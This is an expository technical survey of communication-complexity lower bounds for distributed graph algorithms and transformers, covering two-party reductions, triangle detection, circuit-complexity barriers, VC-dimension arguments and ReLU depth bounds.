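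A lower bound that allows for error needs both a hard communication problem and a simulation that tolerates error. Pointer chasing remains hard for randomized protocols, but the theorem of Chen, Peng and Wu covers only decoders that are always right.

### A party can always send its whole input

Alice can always send Bob her whole string, so no problem on m-bit strings requires more than m + 1 bits of communication. A reduction therefore can't prove a depth bound much above m/(2 · wp · |cut|), however hard the task is.

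In a graph of 1,000 nodes split into two halves of 500, each half has 124,750 possible edges, so 124,750 bits are enough to describe its edges. If one edge joins the halves and carries 8,192 bits in each direction, 16,384 bits can cross per layer, and no reduction of this kind can show that a network needs more than eight layers. If 500 such edges join them, the full description of a half can cross in one layer.

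When every pair of nodes exchanges messages, a setting distributed computing researchers call the congested clique, the cut has 250,000 edges. One-bit messages can then carry Alice's half across in one layer, so two-party reductions give no useful lower bound for yes-or-no questions about a graph.

The same limit applies to attention. Simulating a layer of 100 heads of GPT-3's size takes about 420,000 bits of communication for one output position. If Alice holds half of N tokens and each token has 16 bits, she can send her entire input in 8N bits. The reduction therefore cannot produce a contradiction for any task when N is below 52,500, and GPT-3 read at most 2,048 tokens.

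For a particular task, the largest lower bound the method can prove may be much smaller, because there may be a better protocol than sending everything. For example, to compute the shortest distance between every pair of nodes in a weighted graph, Alice can send Bob the distance, within her half, from each of her nodes to each endpoint of a cut edge, and Bob can do the same. These distances are enough because every shortest path breaks into pieces that each lie within one half. Sending them takes order n · |cut| · log n bits, and order |cut| · log n bits can cross the cut per round, so the method can prove a lower bound of at most order n rounds. Abboud and colleagues proved that this limit holds for every choice of graph and communication problem. In 2021, the best deterministic algorithm they cited took about n^(3/2) rounds, so proving it optimal would have required another method.

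For graph degeneracy, a fixed-cut reduction can prove almost no lower bound. A graph has degeneracy at most k if repeatedly removing nodes with at most k remaining neighbours eventually removes them all. Alice and Bob can each do this in their own half and tell the other whenever a cut edge loses an endpoint. Each cut edge disappears at most once, so the messages total order |cut| · log n bits, which is as much as a single round carries across the cut. This is why Blin and colleagues needed a moving border between the parties to get their bound of about √n. They also extended the fixed-cut framework with a reduction from pointer chasing, which gave a weaker bound of about n^(1/3).

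### Why triangles escape

The reductions fail most strikingly on triangle detection. One party always holds at least two of a triangle's corners and therefore sees all three edges, so it can announce the triangle with one bit. This is true for every hard family, cut and string encoding, so the reductions can prove only a trivial bound.

The argument assumes that nodes know their neighbours' identifiers. Dropping this assumption makes little difference, because nodes can learn the identifiers in one layer with messages of order log n bits.

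A proof about triangles must track what individual nodes can distinguish, because neither half of the graph, taken as a whole, ever lacks the information. *Fooling Views* (Abboud, Censor-Hillel and colleagues, 2017) develops a technique that does this. In its simplest result, node u has exactly two neighbours, v and w, and every other node has Δ neighbours. After one round, u must decide whether v and w are adjacent.

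1. The message from v to u depends on the list of v's other Δ − 1 neighbours. If messages are short, there are fewer messages than lists, so v must send u the same message for different lists.
2. Say that v can fool u about w if v sends the same message for some list that contains w and some list that doesn't. If a message has fewer than (Δ − 1) · log₂((n − 2)/(2(Δ − 1))) bits, then v can fool u about at least half of the possible nodes w.
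3. By averaging, some node w exists about which at least half of the other nodes can fool u.
4. The count in step 2 also shows that w can fool u about at least one of those nodes. Let v be that node.

Now u receives the same two messages whether or not the edge between v and w exists, so it must answer wrongly in one case. For 1,002 nodes and Δ = 11, the messages need at least 57 bits. Listing ten neighbours takes 100 bits, which is within a factor of two of the best possible.

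This result applies when every node must output whether it is in a triangle. For plain detection, the same technique showed that networks with one-bit messages need Ω(log* n) rounds, even when every node has two neighbours. Removing one edge from each of two separate triangles and joining the four loose ends crosswise gives a 6-cycle. The proof shows that, round after round, many triples of nodes still cannot distinguish the two graphs. The bound is tiny, but earlier techniques gave no bound.

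In 2018, other researchers proved that even randomised algorithms can't detect triangles in a single CONGEST round. The first CONGEST bound beyond one round came in *Distributed Triangle Detection is Hard in Few Rounds* (Assadi and Sundaresan, 2025), which proved that detection needs Ω(log log n) rounds with messages of order log n bits, even for randomised algorithms. The proof hides a small hard graph inside a much larger one by giving each node of the small graph many extra neighbours that belong to no triangle. A node doesn't know which of its neighbours are in the small graph, so its first message carries little information about that graph. An algorithm with r rounds on the large graph would therefore yield one with r − 1 rounds on the small graph. Repeating this step until no rounds remain leaves three nodes that each see only two possible edges and would have to decide, without communicating,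 whether all three edges exist.

Each extra round requires a polynomially larger graph, so the bound grows only as log log n. The bound also applies to graph networks of constant width, by Loukas's translation from CONGEST. The best known algorithm takes about n^(1/3) rounds, far more than the lower bound.

### The circuit-complexity obstacle

A simulation in the opposite direction partly explains the gap. Suppose a small Boolean circuit detects triangles. If the machines in a network are well connected, they can divide up the circuit's gates, send results to the machines that need them, and evaluate the circuit in few rounds. A proof that the machines need many rounds would therefore also prove that no small circuit exists. For general graphs, researchers first split the network into well-connected clusters.

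*Distributed Complexity of P_k-freeness* (2024) lists the points where this obstacle starts. The table combines them with the 6-cycle algorithm from 2024 and the round counts that Assadi and Sundaresan report, ignoring logarithmic factors.

| Pattern | Best lower bound | Limit of two-party reductions | Circuit obstacle starts | Rounds that suffice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | log log n | Nothing | At n^ε for any ε > 0 | n^(1/3) |
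| Clique of 4 nodes | √n | √n | Not relevant, since the bounds match | √n |
| Clique of 6 nodes | √n | √n | Above n^(3/5) | n^(2/3) |
| 6-cycle | √n | √n | Above √n | n^(2/3) |

For 6-cycles, both obstacles begin exactly at the known bound. For six-node cliques (six nodes that are all neighbours of one another), there is a gap between √n and n^(3/5), but a two-party reduction can't prove a bound inside it.

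A lower bound beyond the clique threshold would prove that an explicit problem needs circuits of more than linear size, even if the circuits can have polynomial depth. *Quantum Distributed Algorithms for Detection of Cliques*, the 2022 paper that proved the threshold, describes such a result, which nobody could prove for decades, as a major breakthrough.

That changed in November 2026. OpenAI proved that a class of tensor networks, which are small arrays of numbers joined along shared indices, needs super-linear size to decide whether a list contains a repeated element. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) adds a computer-checked proof that Boolean circuits with two-input gates translate into such networks, which extends the bound to circuits. Needing a super-linear circuit bound is therefore no longer a reason to give up on a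 problem. But the new bound is for repeated elements, so a polynomial bound for triangles in CONGEST would still have to include a proof that triangle detection has no near-linear circuits.

OpenAI's paper also established that the exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is exactly 9/4. Assadi and Sundaresan cite an all-to-all algorithm that detects triangles in about n^(1−2/ω) rounds, so the new value reduces the number of rounds from about n^0.157 to about n^(1/9). Any lower bound above a constant for a yes-or-no problem in this model would again imply new circuit lower bounds.

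For transformers, the relevant circuits are threshold circuits of constant depth and polynomial size, a class called TC⁰. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) reviews the proof that a transformer of constant depth and precision of order log n can do no more than such circuits. There is also a converse. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) shows that constant-depth transformers match TC⁰ exactly if their precision grows with the input and they may add polynomially many blank tokens. So a proof that these transformers can't solve some problem is a proof that the problem lies outside TC⁰. (Both results are for uniform circuits, meaning that a simple program can generate the circuit for each input length.)

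Most such questions remain open, including whether TC⁰ contains every problem that ordinary circuits of logarithmic depth can solve. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) assumes that it doesn't and derives its hardness result from that assumption. In 2018, Chen noted that no one had ruled out that polynomial-size threshold circuits of depth two could solve every problem in NEXP, the problems whose solutions can be checked in exponential time. The 2026 bounds of about n^2.5 gates do not rule it out either.

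The proofs of VP ≠ VNP by Anthropic and OpenAI in November 2026 don't settle it either. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) gives Anthropic's bound as exp(Ω(log^(4/3) n)) and OpenAI's as exp(Ω(log^(5/4) n)), both of which grow faster than any polynomial. But these bounds apply to circuits built from addition and multiplication gates, and a threshold gate is neither.

The communication bounds for transformers avoid the obstacle because they apply only to narrow networks. Once a position can receive as many bits as the whole input contains, one layer can gather the entire input there, and the communication method no longer gives a nontrivial lower bound.

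Blin and colleagues give a different kind of conditional result, showing that computing degeneracy in n^(1−ε) rounds with modest local computation would give a large parallel speedup for evaluating Boolean circuits. Most researchers consider such a speedup unlikely, so the result is evidence that degeneracy needs a nearly linear number of rounds, while the unconditional proof gives a lower bound of only √n.

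A second barrier comes from Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich, who called a lower-bound proof natural if it relies on a property that many functions have, that is quick to check from a function's table of values, and that no function with small circuits has. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, TC⁰ can compute functions that look random, so no natural proof can show that a problem lies outside TC⁰. Many communication bounds rely on the table having high rank, which is common among random functions and quick to check. An argument based on rank alone therefore can't be expected to prove lower bounds against TC⁰.

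### Networks with unlimited precision

Arunachalam and colleagues observe that nearly all known lower bounds on transformer width come from communication complexity. These bounds require limited precision, because a real number with unlimited digits can store a whole input string. Alice's partial sum in an attention head could then contain her entire input, and the number of bits exchanged would no longer be bounded.

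In 2025, Alexander Kozachinskiy and co-authors counted real numbers instead of bits. Their method uses VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a family of yes-or-no functions is. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of points the family shatters, meaning that for every way of labelling the points yes or no, some function in the family produces those labels.

To apply it, we divide the input positions between Alice and Bob. Each choice of Bob's tokens turns the task into a yes-or-no function of Alice's tokens. The task's splitting dimension is the largest VC dimension this family of functions can have under any division.

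In a one-layer transformer, Bob's tokens affect the output only through his partial sums, which are m + 1 real numbers for each of H heads. So a function in the family has only H(m + 1) real parameters. A classical theorem bounds the VC dimension of a family with k real parameters, at any precision, by order kt, where t is the number of arithmetic operations and comparisons needed to evaluate a function. If the final feedforward network has S weights and ReLU neurons, the splitting dimension is therefore at most of order Hm(Hm + S).

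Disjointness on s-bit strings has a splitting dimension of at least s. To see this for s = 3, let Alice's points be the strings 100, 010 and 001. For any subset of these, Bob can choose a string that overlaps with exactly that subset by putting 1s in the corresponding positions. The task of matching triples encodes disjointness, so one layer can't solve it unless H, m or S grows as a power of the sequence length. Kozachinskiy and co-authors proved the same for composing two functions or two relations.

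Equality has a splitting dimension of only 1, because Bob's string can't equal two different strings of Alice's. The method therefore gives no bound for equality, and none is possible, since one head with unlimited precision can subtract Bob's string from Alice's as binary numbers and check whether the result is zero.

The proof without the precision limit gives a weaker bound. With a small final network, it forces Hm up only to about the square root of the string length. The bound must also count the size of the final network, because an arbitrary final network could decode a single number that contains the whole input. The communication bounds leave that size unrestricted. The proof also covers only one layer, because in a second layer Bob's sums already depend on Alice's tokens.

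The same idea explains the n^(1/4) bound for sigmoid networks. The task is to look up one of n bits at a given address. The 2^n possible tables label the n addresses in every possible way, so the VC dimension is at least n. In a network with s gates, the table affects the output only through one real number per gate, and the VC dimension of such a family is known to be at most of order s⁴. So s must be at least of order n^(1/4). For depth two, *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* raises the bound to Ω(n/log n), which is nearly tight.

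That paper also uses random restrictions, which aren't subject to the ceiling on communication. Fixing most of the inputs at random makes most threshold gates constant, and the circuit that remains is too small for what is left of the task. Daniel Kane and Ryan Williams used this method in 2016 to prove a lower bound of about n^1.5 gates for depth-two threshold circuits, while Alice and Bob's gate-by-gate protocol gives at most a linear bound. Sigmoid gates don't become constant, so the 2026 paper approximates them with short Taylor series. It obtains lower bounds of about n^1.5 gates and n^2.5 wires at depth three, for networks with polynomially bounded weights and a noticeable margin.

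For ReLU networks with real outputs, Krishnan and Mossel (2026), in *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs*, count a different quantity. Their function assigns a different prime to each of its n input bits and outputs the square root of the product of the primes whose bits are 1. For two bits, the outputs are 1, √2, √3 and √6. For any n, none of the 2^n outputs is a sum of rational multiples of the others.

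On binary inputs, the output of a ReLU network is a sum over paths from the inputs to the output. Each path contributes either 0 or the product of the weights along it. A network of depth d and width w has order w^d paths, so it can't produce 2^n independent numbers unless w^d = Ω(2^n). For n = 100 and w = 1,000, this requires about ten layers. A network of constant width and depth n + 1 computes the function exactly.

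This bound no longer holds if the output needs only polynomially many correct digits, because TC⁰ circuits can compute those. Krishnan and Mossel also explain why they didn't prove a similar result for yes-or-no outputs. The expression ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z) equals 1 for every integer z ≥ 0 and 0 for every negative integer, so two ReLU neurons can replace a threshold gate. A problem that ReLU networks of polynomial width can't solve at any constant depth would therefore lie outside TC⁰.

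### Hard inputs, typical inputs and training

Typical inputs can be much easier than a hard family. For example, a random graph on n nodes where each edge exists with probability q almost certainly contains a triangle if q is well above 1/n and almost certainly doesn't if q is well below. Nodes that know q can therefore usually tell whether there is a triangle without communicating. *What can be computed in average anonymous networks?* (2026) reports that even finding a triangle takes only about as many rounds as the diameter for a wide range of q.

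Restricting the inputs can have the same effect. The nearly linear bound for the diameter still holds for planar graphs, which can be drawn without crossing edges, if the edges have weights. Abboud and colleagues note that it fails for unweighted planar graphs.

Problems that require long answers are an exception, as with naming random graphs. Listing every triangle takes about n^(1/3) rounds even on random graphs with edge probability q = 1/2. Some node must report so many triangles that its answer reveals order n^(4/3) bits about edges elsewhere in the graph, but it can receive only order n log n bits per round.

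A network above the bound may also fail to learn the task in training, as both Loukas's graph networks and the recurrent networks of Bhattamishra and colleagues did. The constructions that match the bounds are little help, since some require weights or margins that no trained network would have.

Explaining a model's mistakes by these theorems is therefore risky. In their 2026 survey, Yuan and colleagues listed low scores on hard mathematics benchmarks, such as 29.2% for GPT 5.2 Pro on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, among the shortcomings of current models in discrete reasoning. But the communication bounds they review limit a single pass through a network, and these models write out long chains of intermediate steps. Later the same year, AI systems proved VP ≠ VNP.
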